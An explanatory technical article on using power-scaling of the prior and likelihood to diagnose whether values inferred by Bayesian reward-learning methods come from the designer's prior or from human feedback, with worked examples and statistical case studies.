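# Power-scaling the prior and the likelihood to test what drives values inferred from human feedback

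## What does it mean for inferred values to come from the prior or from the feedback?

Reward learning methods in artificial intelligence use human feedback to infer what people want. The feedback can be a choice between two outcomes, a demonstration of a task, or a written objective. From it the methods produce a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour, and a machine then acts to score highly. Engineers use these methods because a good reward function is hard to write by hand. Some of the methods are Bayesian, which means they start with a probability for each candidate reward function and revise those probabilities as feedback arrives. They therefore end with a probability distribution over possible human values instead of a single best guess.

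That spread depends on the starting probabilities, which somebody chose before any feedback came in, and on the feedback, interpreted through a model of how people give it. A household robot might end up 90 per cent sure that its owner cares more about safety than speed, either because the owner taught it that or because a programmer put it there at the start. Power-scaling is a statistical check for telling these cases apart. It slightly strengthens or weakens either the starting probabilities or the feedback and measures how much the result changes.

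### Bayes' rule for reward weights

Most of the reward functions discussed here are weighted sums. A behaviour ξ has measurable features φ(ξ), such as how quickly the robot finishes and how few things it knocks over, and its reward is r(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ). The weights θ determine how much each feature counts. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the features can be non-linear functions of the situation, which makes this form less restrictive than it looks. Once someone has chosen the features, learning values means learning θ.

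Write D for the feedback. Bayes' rule is then

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability of the weights before any feedback. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability, according to a model of the human, that a person with weights θ would have given the feedback D. The posterior, p(θ | D), is the product of the two, divided by p(D) so that the probabilities add up to one.

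For any two candidates θ₁ and θ₂ the term p(D) cancels, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [p(θ₁ | D) / p(θ₂ | D)] = log [p(θ₁) / p(θ₂)] + log [p(D | θ₁) / p(D | θ₂)]

The left side is the lead of θ₁ over θ₂ after the feedback. The first term on the right is the part of that lead that comes from the prior, and the second is the part that comes from the feedback. This gives "coming from" an exact meaning, at least for two candidates at a time. But the posterior contains only the sum, so we can't recover the two parts from the posterior alone.

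### A model of people who sometimes choose badly

The likelihood needs some account of how people choose. If the model assumed that people always pick the best option, one slip of the finger would rule out the true reward function for good. The usual model therefore allows mistakes, and makes them rarer as they become more costly. A person facing a set of options picks option c with probability proportional to exp(β × reward of c):

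P(c | θ) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum running over all the options c′

Here β is the rationality coefficient, the assumed consistency with which a person picks the higher-reward option. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best option. With two options whose rewards differ by 2, and β = 1, the better one wins 88 per cent of the time. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, or the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as the most widely used model of human feedback. They also note that leaving β out of the formula, as many papers do, amounts to setting it to 1. (What a different β does to the inference is a question of its own.)

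The formula also applies to feedback that isn't an explicit choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that about ten kinds of feedback fit it once a researcher specifies the options the person was choosing among, perhaps without noticing, and a "grounding function" that maps each option to robot behaviour so that the option can be given a reward. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown, and each maps to itself. For a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the person could have demonstrated. For a written reward function, they are all the reward functions available to the designer, and the value of each is the true reward of the behaviour it would produce in the robot. Even switching a robot off counts as a choice between letting it carry on and having it stand still for the rest of the episode.

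In one of their illustrations, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it, and its reward has three weights, for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean, and reaching a goal. A person compares two paths that both end at the goal. The answer rules out reward functions on which walking over the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal weight, because both paths reach the goal. Unless the prior makes the weights depend on each other, the posterior for the goal weight is the same as its prior. Feedback can therefore determine one weight in a posterior while another still reflects the choices of whoever set the prior.

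### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and its priors

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the form that later Bayesian work builds on. They started from the observation that demonstrations rarely identify a single reward function. In their example, an agent keeps choosing to return to a state from which it moves at random to one of three states, including the one it is already in. A high reward on any of the three would explain this behavior, so they argued for a probability distribution over rewards.

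Their likelihood is the noisy-choice model applied to actions. The probability that an expert takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the total reward, discounted over time, from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. They call the coefficient α, but later papers mostly use β. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise the reward and follows a fixed policy, which lets them multiply the probabilities of separate actions. This is still the standard set-up. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same likelihood in the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels, on two Atari games.

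Ramachandran and Amir proposed several priors over rewards. Someone with no opinion about the rewards can use a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly between a lower and an upper limit. If most states probably have negligible reward, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits better, since both peak at zero. For planning problems, where a few goal states are valuable and the rest are not, they proposed a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range. They also built a prior for adventure games in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon. It uses the Ising model from physics to make neighbouring states likely to have related rewards, and it recovered the true rewards significantly better than a uniform or Gaussian prior did. The prior influenced the inferred rewards a good deal and made them more accurate, so finding that inferred values depend on the prior doesn't by itself mean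 they are wrong.

They also proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, the original non-Bayesian algorithm, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, gives the same answer as picking the single most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours reward functions that are close to zero in most places. So the original method has an implicit prior, which can influence the inferred values even though nobody had to write it down.

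Later researchers often used a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir had already done so in their main experiments, where they drew the true rewards from a Gaussian. Brown and Niekum assume a uniform prior and leave the effects of other priors to future work. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also assumes one, and mentions that other priors could include knowledge of the task or the demonstrator. The choice matters more than its brief treatment suggests. Brown and Niekum wanted high-confidence limits on how much worse a learned policy could be than the best one, for cases like a hospital robot lifting a patient out of bed. They compute those limits from samples of the posterior, so the prior's influence on the posterior carries over to the limits.

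Other papers have used more informative priors. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) uses a Dirichlet prior, which can favour some weights over others, for a robot that may already have some known preference among terrains. The paper's uniform alternative gives zero probability to the case where all the weights are equal, because any demonstration would then look optimal. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports one experiment with a prior built from earlier participants' data and another with a uniform prior, to imitate a designer who has no such data. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the prior's influence explicitly adjustable through the variance of a Gaussian prior on the reward parameters. The variance sets how far an expert's demonstrations can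 move the parameters, and as it shrinks to zero the demonstrations stop having any effect.

A uniform prior is also an assumption about what the person values. The human-robot study gives health a weight w and time a weight 1 − w. If w is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that health counts at least three times as much as time is one quarter before the person has done anything. A prior that is uniform over another description of the same trade-off, such as the logarithm of the ratio between the weights within fixed limits, would generally give a different probability.

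### Same winner, different reasons

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the ambiguity. A robot's behaviour has two features, speed and care. Three candidate reward functions weight these features differently: Careful (0, 2), Balanced (1, 1) and Fast (2, 0). Their prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. The owner answers three questions, each a choice between two behaviours. β is set to 1.

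Suppose first that the three questions are easy. In each, one behaviour is one unit faster and one unit more careful than the other. Its reward is higher by 2 under all three candidates, so under each candidate the owner has a 0.881 probability of choosing it. The owner chooses it all three times.

Now suppose that each question asks the owner to choose between two behaviours, one of which is a unit more careful but a unit slower than the other. The more careful behaviour is better by 2 under Careful, equal under Balanced, and worse by 2 under Fast. The owner picks it each time.

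| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood, easy questions | Posterior, easy questions | Likelihood, trade-off questions | Posterior, trade-off questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.50 | 0.683 | 0.50 | 0.683 | 0.900 |
| Balanced | 0.30 | 0.683 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.683 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Careful ends up with the highest probability in both cases. After the easy questions, it leads only because it started ahead, and a hundred more such questions would not change that. After the trade-off questions, its lead comes mostly from the owner's answers. On the logarithmic scale, the prior contributes 0.51 to Careful's lead over Balanced in both cases, while the answers contribute 0 after the easy questions and 1.70 after the trade-off questions. Reversing the prior, so that Fast starts at 0.5 and Careful at 0.2, confirms this. Fast now leads after the easy questions,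 but Careful still leads after the trade-off questions, at 0.78.

The designer's final confidence in a reward function, whether 0.900 or 0.50, doesn't show whether it came from the prior or the feedback. A designer who began with a prior of 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001 and asked only the easy questions would finish with exactly the posterior in the last column. How well the winning reward function fits the data doesn't show it either, because Careful gives the owner's answers a probability of 0.683 in both cases.

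Comparing the prior with the posterior is enough for a table with three rows, but it gets harder with dozens of weights and a posterior that exists only as a few thousand samples. The comparison also doesn't show how the posterior would change if the prior were slightly different, which is often what one wants to know.

### Priors that mattered in practice

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They recorded the faces of 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined their pay. Picking up a passenger earned 6 points, hitting a roadblock lost 1 and hitting a parked car lost 5. A neural network trained on the recordings then supplied the likelihood for a Bayesian inference about which of the six possible rankings of these events was correct.

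In an appendix, Cui and colleagues ran the inference from six different priors, 100 times over. One prior was uniform, and the others favoured the correct ordering, its exact reverse, or a near miss with the passenger in first place and the two collisions swapped. In four of the six cases, the inference reached the true ordering after enough reactions. Recovery was hardest from the prior that put 0.9 on the near miss. The other five orderings split the remaining 0.1 equally, so the near miss started out 45 times as probable as the true ordering. Cui and colleagues concluded that the inference was in general "sensitive to the prior used" and recommended a uniform prior unless there is a good reason to use another.

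The near-miss prior took many more reactions to correct than the prior that favoured the exact reverse, probably because it was wrong about which of the two collisions was worse, and people's faces revealed little about that. When the researchers in the same study plotted facial gestures around each kind of event, the patterns for the two collisions were strikingly similar. Faces distinguished good events from bad ones better than they distinguished bad from worse. A uniform prior would remove the initial error, but it would not make the faces any easier to read.

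This was a good test, but it is hard to repeat elsewhere because it depended on knowing the true ordering and on inventing alternative priors by hand. With real human values, nobody knows the true ordering. Cui and colleagues also remark that giving the likelihood more weight would bring the inference to the correct ordering sooner. Power-scaling changes the weight of the likelihood too, though they were interested in faster learning rather than diagnosis.

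A posterior can also stay close to the prior because of how it is computed. Computing a posterior over rewards exactly is usually impossible, so researchers approximate it. Bajgar and colleagues compared two approximations, an earlier one called AVRIL and a newer one, with a slower sampling method that they treated as the truth. They used 100 grid worlds of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations in each. AVRIL has a setting that controls how closely the inferred rewards must agree with the inferred values of actions. When that setting was too low, the posterior returned to the prior, whatever the demonstrations contained. Even at the best setting, AVRIL's averages were too close to the prior and its confidence was too high. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in only 52 per cent of squares, against 90 per cent for the newer method. Someone who saw only AVRIL's output could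 easily conclude that the demonstrations were uninformative, when the approximation had caused the problem.

Their demonstrations also covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, which left a lot of uncertainty about the rest. The policy that was best under the true rewards did poorly when Bajgar and colleagues scored it by the posterior, because it went through squares where negative rewards were still possible. A cautious learner would have avoided those squares. Where a person has shown the machine little or nothing, the prior strongly influences what the machine does.

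Power-scaling comes from general statistics, not from research on learned rewards. In *priorsense*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2026) present a package for the programming language R that does power-scaling without refitting the model, and they list ecology, medicine and psychology among the fields that have used the package. Literature searches up to December 2026 found no published application to a posterior over reward functions. The worked examples that follow, like the careful robot above, are therefore original calculations that are not based on experiments.

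## How does power-scaling test a posterior?

The method comes from Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), who set it out in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*. They wanted a check that was cheap enough to run routinely, partly because so many people use the default priors that come with statistical software. The check replaces one factor in Bayes' rule with its α-th power:

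Scaling the prior: new posterior ∝ p(θ)^α × p(D | θ)

Scaling the likelihood: new posterior ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)^α

At α = 1 nothing changes. On the logarithmic scale, one candidate's lead over another is the sum of a part from the prior and a part from the feedback. Scaling the prior multiplies the first part by α and leaves the second unchanged, and scaling the likelihood does the reverse. Setting α = 2 on the likelihood has the same effect as receiving all the feedback a second time, with identical answers.

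The robot with three candidate reward functions makes a convenient test case. Its owner answered either three easy questions, which could not distinguish the candidates, or three trade-off questions, which could. The table gives the posterior probability of Careful under different values of α. The last column is the slope at α = 1, the rate at which that probability changes per doubling of α. (These are original calculations, like the example itself.)

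| Questions | Factor scaled | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Prior | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.117 |
| Easy | Likelihood | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Trade-off | Prior | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.032 |
| Trade-off | Likelihood | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.108 |

Only the prior matters after the easy questions, while both matter after the trade-off questions, the likelihood more than three times as much as the prior. Power-scaling also distinguishes the two designers whose posteriors were identical. The designer who started out confident and asked only easy questions would get a slope of 0.141 for the prior and 0 for the likelihood. The designer who asked about trade-offs would get 0.032 for the prior and 0.108 for the likelihood.

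### What a power does to a prior

Raising a common prior to the power α changes its parameters in a simple way. A normal distribution keeps its mean, and its standard deviation σ becomes σ/√α, so α = 2 reduces it to 71 per cent of its original value. An exponential distribution's rate λ becomes αλ. A beta distribution, which covers quantities between 0 and 1, changes from beta(a, b) to beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1).

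Power-scaling cannot bring back a reward function that the prior excluded, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. It also cannot shift the mean of a normal prior. Kallioinen and colleagues note that a posterior that shows no sensitivity to power-scaling could still be sensitive to some other change in the prior.

Power-scaling can't test a uniform prior. Uniform on 0 to 1 is beta(1, 1), which the formula above leaves unchanged for every α. A constant raised to a power is another constant, which disappears when the probabilities are made to add up to one. The modelling package that Kallioinen and colleagues used, brms, puts flat priors on regression coefficients by default, and they had to replace these before they could check anything. *Package {priorsense}* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2026), the manual for their software, requires the log prior to vary across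 the draws.

Power-scaling leaves a uniform prior unchanged, so its prior sensitivity is zero whether or not it influences the inferred values. This is a problem for reward learning, where uniform priors are common. The sensitivity also depends on how the prior is coded. Suppose a weight w is uniform between 0 and 1, and a programmer codes it as its log-odds, log(w/(1 − w)), which many samplers prefer. The prior density on that scale is w(1 − w). Power-scaling that density and converting back to w gives beta(α, α), which changes with α. Two programmers with the same prior and the same feedback could therefore get different prior sensitivities, one zero and the other nonzero. Scaling the likelihood doesn't have this problem, since a likelihood is not a density over w.

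### From posterior draws to a distance

Kallioinen and colleagues reuse the draws from the original posterior, so they don't have to refit the model each time they change α. Refitting a slow model could take hours each time. In their case studies, they mostly used the default settings of the Stan software, which give 4,000 draws.

Each draw θ gets a weight equal to the new posterior density divided by the old one. Nearly everything cancels:

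weight for scaling the prior = p(θ)^α p(D | θ) / [p(θ) p(D | θ)] = p(θ)^(α−1)

weight for scaling the likelihood = p(D | θ)^(α−1)

The weighted draws then approximate draws from the new posterior. The normalising constants, which are usually impossible to compute, cancel when the weights are divided by their sum, so the method needs only the draws and the log prior and log likelihood at each draw. When α is close to 1, the weights differ little. At α = 1.01, a draw with ten times the prior density of another gets only 1.023 times its weight.

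Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few draws receive most of the weight, because the estimate then depends on those few. Keeping α near 1 limits how uneven the weights can get. Pareto smoothing reduces the problem further. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, to the largest weights and replaces them with values from that curve. The fit also yields a number, k, that measures how heavy the tail is, and a high k means the result shouldn't be trusted. If smoothing isn't enough, moment matching can shift the draws towards the new posterior, though it is off by default in the current software.

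The next step compares the original and reweighted draws, one parameter at a time. Comparing means or standard deviations is sometimes most useful, but for a general-purpose measure, Kallioinen and colleagues compare the two cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability that the parameter lies below each value. With S original draws, the function rises by 1/S at each draw. After reweighting, it rises at the same values, but by each draw's normalised weight.

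Call the two functions P and Q. The cumulative Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

CJS(P ‖ Q) = ∫ P log₂[2P / (P + Q)] dθ + (1 / (2 ln 2)) ∫ (Q − P) dθ

and the distance used in the check is

distance = √{ [CJS(P ‖ Q) + CJS(Q ‖ P)] / ∫ (P + Q) dθ }

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are the same and can't exceed 1. Using cumulative functions avoids having to estimate a smooth density from the draws, which would need more draws and can produce artefacts. The divergence changes if the parameter's sign is flipped, so the method computes the distance with the original sign and with the sign flipped, and keeps the larger value.

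The last step turns distances into a slope. The distance grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of α, in both directions from α = 1, so the method takes one small step each way, averages, and divides by the size of the step in doublings:

D = [distance at α = 1/(1 + δ) + distance at α = 1 + δ] / [2 log₂(1 + δ)]

with δ = 0.01. Running this once with the prior scaled gives the prior sensitivity of a parameter, and once more with the likelihood scaled gives the likelihood sensitivity.

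### The slope of a posterior mean

For a mean there is a shortcut that needs no finite steps. Differentiating the weighted average with respect to log₂ α, at α = 1, gives

slope of the mean of θ = ln 2 × Cov(log p(θ), θ)

where the covariance is over the posterior draws. For likelihood scaling, log p(D | θ) takes the place of log p(θ). The formula makes good intuitive sense. If the draws with high values of θ are also the ones the prior likes, strengthening the prior pushes the mean up. If the log prior is unrelated to θ across the draws, a slightly stronger prior leaves the mean where it was.

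The same formula works for the average of any function of θ. If the function equals 1 for Careful and 0 for the other candidates, its average is the probability of Careful, and the formula gives the slopes in the robot table.

Kallioinen and colleagues illustrate the method with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, and data equivalent to a normal likelihood of mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The posterior has mean 4.31 and standard deviation 0.93. Halving α on the prior raises the posterior mean to 4.63, and doubling α lowers it to 3.79. The posterior covariance of θ with the log prior is −0.59, so the slope of the mean is −0.41 per doubling of α, or about 0.44 posterior standard deviations in size.

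Scaling the likelihood instead gives a slope of +0.41, exactly opposite. The two slopes must cancel in any posterior that is symmetric about its mean, because the log prior and log likelihood add up to the log posterior, apart from a constant, and the log posterior then has zero covariance with θ. So when the mean moves in opposite directions under the two kinds of scaling, the prior is pulling it away from where the data would put it, but the opposite directions alone don't show that the pull is large.

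### How much sensitivity is a lot?

Kallioinen and colleagues treat a D of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. They chose this threshold because it worked reasonably well in their experiments, and they describe it as a guide that users can adjust. They equate a D of 0.05 with the mean of a standard normal distribution moving by a little over 0.3 standard deviations when α changes by a factor of two, or with its standard deviation changing by a little over 30 per cent.

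The slope of 0.44 standard deviations in the worked example is well above that threshold. Whether a shift of 0.3 standard deviations matters in practice depends on the decision being made. Suppose a robot is choosing between two plans whose ranking reverses at some value of θ. A much smaller shift could change the robot's choice if the posterior is close to that value, while a shift of a full standard deviation could have no effect on its behaviour if the posterior is far from it.

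### Reading the two sensitivities together

The diagnosis depends on which of the two sensitivities are above the threshold:

| | Low likelihood sensitivity | High likelihood sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low prior sensitivity** | No diagnosis | The data dominate |
| **High prior sensitivity** | Weak likelihood | Possible prior-data conflict |

If the posterior had low sensitivity to power-scaling both the prior and the likelihood, neither the prior nor the data would be very informative. Kallioinen and colleagues expect such a model to show other problems during fitting, and don't examine the case further.

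When the data dominate, the posterior barely responds to the prior, which is what default priors are meant to achieve. The paper's example is a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 and the same likelihood as before. Scaling either the prior or the likelihood moves the posterior mean by only 0.03 per doubling. But scaling the likelihood also narrows the posterior by about 34 per cent per doubling, just as more observations would, and this is enough to push the likelihood sensitivity over the threshold. So in a healthy model, the likelihood sensitivity mostly reflects the posterior narrowing around a stable estimate.

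Kallioinen and colleagues associate high sensitivity to both the prior and the likelihood with prior-data conflict, where an informative prior disagrees with the data but the data aren't strong enough to override it. The pattern directly shows only that both factors influence the posterior, so the label should be "possible prior-data conflict". Older tests for conflict instead measure how surprising the data are under the prior.

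High prior sensitivity with low likelihood sensitivity suggests a weak likelihood. Suppose a researcher believes that an event happens about once in 1,000 cases, collects 100 observations and sees no events. The chance of seeing none is 90 per cent if the belief is right and 82 per cent if the true rate is twice as high. The observations hardly distinguish the two rates, so the posterior depends mostly on the prior. For inferred values, one would expect this pattern when a person's feedback had no bearing on the weight in question.

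"Weak" here means weak relative to the prior. As priorsense's *sensitivity diagnostic* page explains, a prior can be so concentrated that even good data have little effect on the posterior. The same diagnosis can therefore come from a designer who is nearly certain in advance or from a person whose answers are uninformative. Trying a weaker prior helps to tell these cases apart. If the data are informative, the dependence on the prior may go away, but if they are uninformative, the prior will always matter.

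### Priors with several levels

Many Bayesian models put a prior on the parameters of another prior. A system that learns from many users might give each user their own reward weights θ, and assume that these weights come from a population whose average and spread are φ. The full prior is then p(θ | φ) × p(φ). In such models, Kallioinen and colleagues scale only the top level, p(φ)^α, and leave p(θ | φ) alone. Changing the prior on φ already affects θ through the population. Scaling p(θ | φ) as well would affect θ a second time, possibly in the opposite direction, and make the result hard to interpret.

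In a model with grouped data, scaling the likelihood imitates more observations within each group, here more answers per user, but not more users. Low likelihood sensitivity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the data are weak overall.

Kallioinen and colleagues tried the top-level rule on a medical data set with 220 observations of 50 children with middle ear infections, some on a drug and some on a placebo. The model gave each child an individual offset, and a parameter τ controlled how similar the offsets were. They compared several priors on τ, including a gamma(9, 0.5) distribution that earlier statisticians had considered unreasonable. Its mean is 18, while the posterior mean of τ under the original prior was 0.36. The check flagged τ under the gamma(9, 0.5) prior without needing the other fits for comparison.

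Power-scaling did not flag the treatment effects or the overall intercept, even though their posteriors differed between the unreasonable prior and the others. Scaling by α near 1 is a local change, too small to reveal this difference. This is a concern for anyone checking a reward posterior, because the doctors presumably cared about the treatment effects, and the warning appeared on a different parameter.

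### Two simulations

Simulated data make the test easier to judge, because researchers know the right answer. In one simulation, Kallioinen and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets of 25 yes-or-no outcomes each. Two predictors, both uniform between −1 and 1, determined the log-odds of a yes. They fitted logistic regressions to the data, with normal priors of standard deviation 2.5 on the two slopes. The model matched the process that generated the data, so any problem had to come from the particular 25 observations.

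The researchers were looking for complete separation, in which a straight line through the predictors divides all the yeses from all the noes. The fit then keeps improving as the coefficients grow, and only the prior limits them. A person who compares options with perfect consistency can produce the same situation. For each data set, the researchers counted how many observations they would have to remove to reach complete separation. Prior sensitivity was high when that number was zero or close to it, and low when it was large. The check thus detected a weakness in the data even though the model had no mistake in it.

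The other simulation tested conflict between the prior and the data. Kallioinen and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 25 observations with four predictors, whose true coefficients were all 0.25, and gave every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then divided the first two predictors by a factor c of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Dividing a predictor by 4 raises its true coefficient from 0.25 to 1, which is further from the centre of the prior, and leaves the outcomes unchanged. As c grew, prior sensitivity rose for the two rescaled coefficients and stayed flat for the others. At c = 4, the likelihood sensitivity of the rescaled coefficients began to fall, which the researchers interpreted as the prior starting to dominate.

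The result is useful, but "conflict" may be too strong a word for it. Even at c = 4, the true coefficient is 1, only one standard deviation from the prior mean, so it isn't surprising under that prior. Rescaling also makes the data less informative about the coefficient. With 25 observations, reducing the predictor's standard deviation to 0.25 lowers the data's precision from 25 to about 1.6, while the prior's precision stays at 1. This loss of information probably causes much of the rise in prior sensitivity, and the simulation doesn't separate its effect from that of the disagreement between the prior and the data.

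### What the check found in real data

Kallioinen and colleagues demonstrate power-scaling on a model that predicts body fat. Measuring body fat accurately requires weighing people under water, so the model uses thirteen easier measurements, such as age, weight and the circumference of various body parts. They gave every coefficient the same normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior had looked reasonable in preliminary checks, and the estimates looked reasonable too, but the coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. No other parameter had a prior sensitivity above 0.03.

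The cause was the scale of the measurements. Wrist size varies little between people, with a variance of 0.83, against 102.65 for the abdomen. A predictor that varies so little needs a large coefficient to have much effect, and the prior discouraged large coefficients. After the researchers matched each prior to the spread of its predictor, the wrist estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity fell to 0.00. Its likelihood sensitivity barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.08. A reward function whose features come in different units could easily have the same fault if the designer gives all the weights the same prior.

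The banknote study is less clear-cut. It used logistic regression to classify 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes from six measurements of each note. This time the priors were matched to the spread of the predictors from the start.

| Measurement | Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.07 | 0.02 | Weak likelihood |
| Left edge | 0.10 | 0.01 | Weak likelihood |
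| Right edge | 0.08 | 0.02 | Weak likelihood |
| Bottom margin | 0.25 | 0.11 | Prior-data conflict |
| Top margin | 0.18 | 0.04 | Weak likelihood |
| Diagonal | 0.13 | 0.05 | Prior-data conflict |

Another program confirmed that the measurements completely separate the genuine notes from the counterfeits. All six coefficients therefore had the same problem, and Kallioinen and colleagues say that the prior sensitivity would remain whatever prior one chose. Two of the six still got the "conflict" label because separable data push the coefficients outwards without limit while the prior holds them back, so both factors noticeably affect some coefficients. The diagnosis can also depend heavily on the threshold, since the top margin and the diagonal got different diagnoses with likelihood sensitivities of 0.04 and 0.05. Someone reading only the last column might look for a mistaken prior belief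 about diagonals, when the problem is that the data place no upper limit on the coefficients.

For crime rates in 47 US states in 1960, Kallioinen and colleagues compared two priors on R², the share of variation that a regression explains, rather than on an ordinary coefficient. Both priors had a mean of 0.3, but one was much more concentrated. The concentrated prior had a sensitivity of 0.17 and gave a median R² of 0.42, while the looser prior had a sensitivity of 0.02 and gave a median of 0.72. The looser prior also predicted somewhat better in cross-validation, scoring −318.9 against −326.7, though each score had a standard error of 4.4. This is one of the few cases with outside evidence, other than a re-estimated coefficient, that a flagged prior was doing harm.

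The other study used a published model of COVID-19 deaths in 14 countries over 100 days. Because the model was complicated, the researchers scaled three of its priors one at a time and looked at predicted deaths instead of parameters. The predictions, mostly those for days 30 to 70, were clearly sensitive to the prior on how much the virus's initial reproduction number varies between countries. For Germany on day 50, scaling that prior and scaling the likelihood moved the average prediction in opposite directions. The researchers weren't surprised by some sensitivity, because the model centres each country's reproduction number on 3.28, a figure from earlier literature. But they thought the justification for the prior deserved another look.

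### The check in current software

The current version of the R package *priorsense*, 1.4.0, was released in September 2026. By default it uses α values of 0.99 and 1.01, a threshold of 0.05, and a limit of 0.5 on the Pareto k. It works with several common modelling packages, and Kallioinen and colleagues mention that ArviZ, a Python suite, has matching diagnostics. The published uses they cite include Vanko and colleagues' 2026 population model of Baltic grey seals, which estimates how many seals the sea can support and how herring affect the seals' reproduction.

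The page on interpreting the diagnostic uses the labels "strong prior / weak likelihood" and "prior-data conflict" for the two diagnoses, while the introduction to priorsense now uses "potential prior-likelihood conflict" for the second. The newer label is more accurate because the check scales the likelihood, which depends on the model as well as the data.

The example in that introduction shows that a conflict label on a parameter doesn't identify which prior is at fault. The model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The prior on the mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the data average 9.8, so the prior and the data clearly conflict. The prior on the standard deviation is fine, as the documentation states. Both parameters still get the conflict label. The mean has sensitivities of 0.390 for the prior and 0.558 for the likelihood, and the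 standard deviation has 0.288 and 0.527. This is probably because a badly placed mean requires a larger standard deviation to fit the data, and because the package scales all the priors together by default.

Users of the priorsense package can now choose which priors to scale. The release note, *Priorsense 1.1.0 now on CRAN*, calls this a major improvement for brms models, where users previously had to scale all the priors together. In a reward model with a separate prior on each weight, scaling the priors one at a time would show which of the designer's assumptions a given inferred value depends on.

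## Which disagreements between prior and data does the test catch, and which does it miss?

When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, simple algebra shows how power-scaling responds to any disagreement between them. Suppose the prior for a reward weight θ has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the feedback is worth one measurement of θ, with value y and standard deviation σ. The response depends on two quantities. The prior share s is the prior's fraction of the total precision, where precision means one over the variance:

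s = (1/τ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

The other quantity, z, is the gap between the data and the prior mean, divided by the standard deviation that the prior and the noise together predict for that gap:

z = (y − m) / √(τ² + σ²)

If the prior is right, a z of 1 is not unusual, but a z of 4 or more in either direction occurs about once in 16,000 times.

### How far the mean moves

The following derivation is original, though it needs only textbook facts about normal distributions. The posterior mean is the weighted average s × m + (1 − s) × y. Raising the prior to the power α multiplies its precision by α, which gives

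posterior mean = [αs × m + (1 − s) × y] / [αs + (1 − s)]

The slope of this at α = 1 is −s(1 − s)(y − m), and measuring α in doublings multiplies it by ln 2, or 0.693. Scaling the likelihood puts α on the other term and produces the same slope with the opposite sign. The posterior standard deviation is τ√s, and dividing by it gives the size of either shift:

shift per doubling, in posterior standard deviations = 0.693 × z × √(s(1 − s))

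The formula reproduces the shifts in the two normal examples from Kallioinen and colleagues. With a prior standard deviation of 2.5, s is 0.138 and z is 1.86, which gives a shift of 0.44. With a standard deviation of 10, s is 0.0099 and z is 0.50, which gives a shift of 0.03.

The shift is the product of z, which measures how surprising the data are, and √(s(1 − s)), which measures how evenly the prior and the data share the precision. The second term peaks at 0.5 when the shares are equal and falls towards zero as either share approaches 1. The table gives the z needed for a shift of 0.3, which is roughly equivalent to the sensitivity threshold.

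| Prior share s | z needed for a shift of 0.3 | Chance of a gap this large if the prior is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 39% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.44 | 15% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4.35 | about 1 in 73,000 |

With equal shares, the test flags a disagreement that would occur by chance more than a third of the time. At shares of 0.01 or 0.99, it can miss one that would almost never occur by chance.

These values of z are probably too high in practice. The test's distance measure reflects changes in spread as well as shifts in the mean, so the two can cross the threshold together when neither would alone. The figure of 0.3 is also imprecise. In the body-fat model, once the priors had been fixed, the coefficients had likelihood sensitivities of about 0.08 to 0.10, although a normal posterior narrows by at most 35 per cent per doubling. This suggests that a change nearer 0.2 is enough to reach 0.05,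 which would lower each z in the table by about a third.

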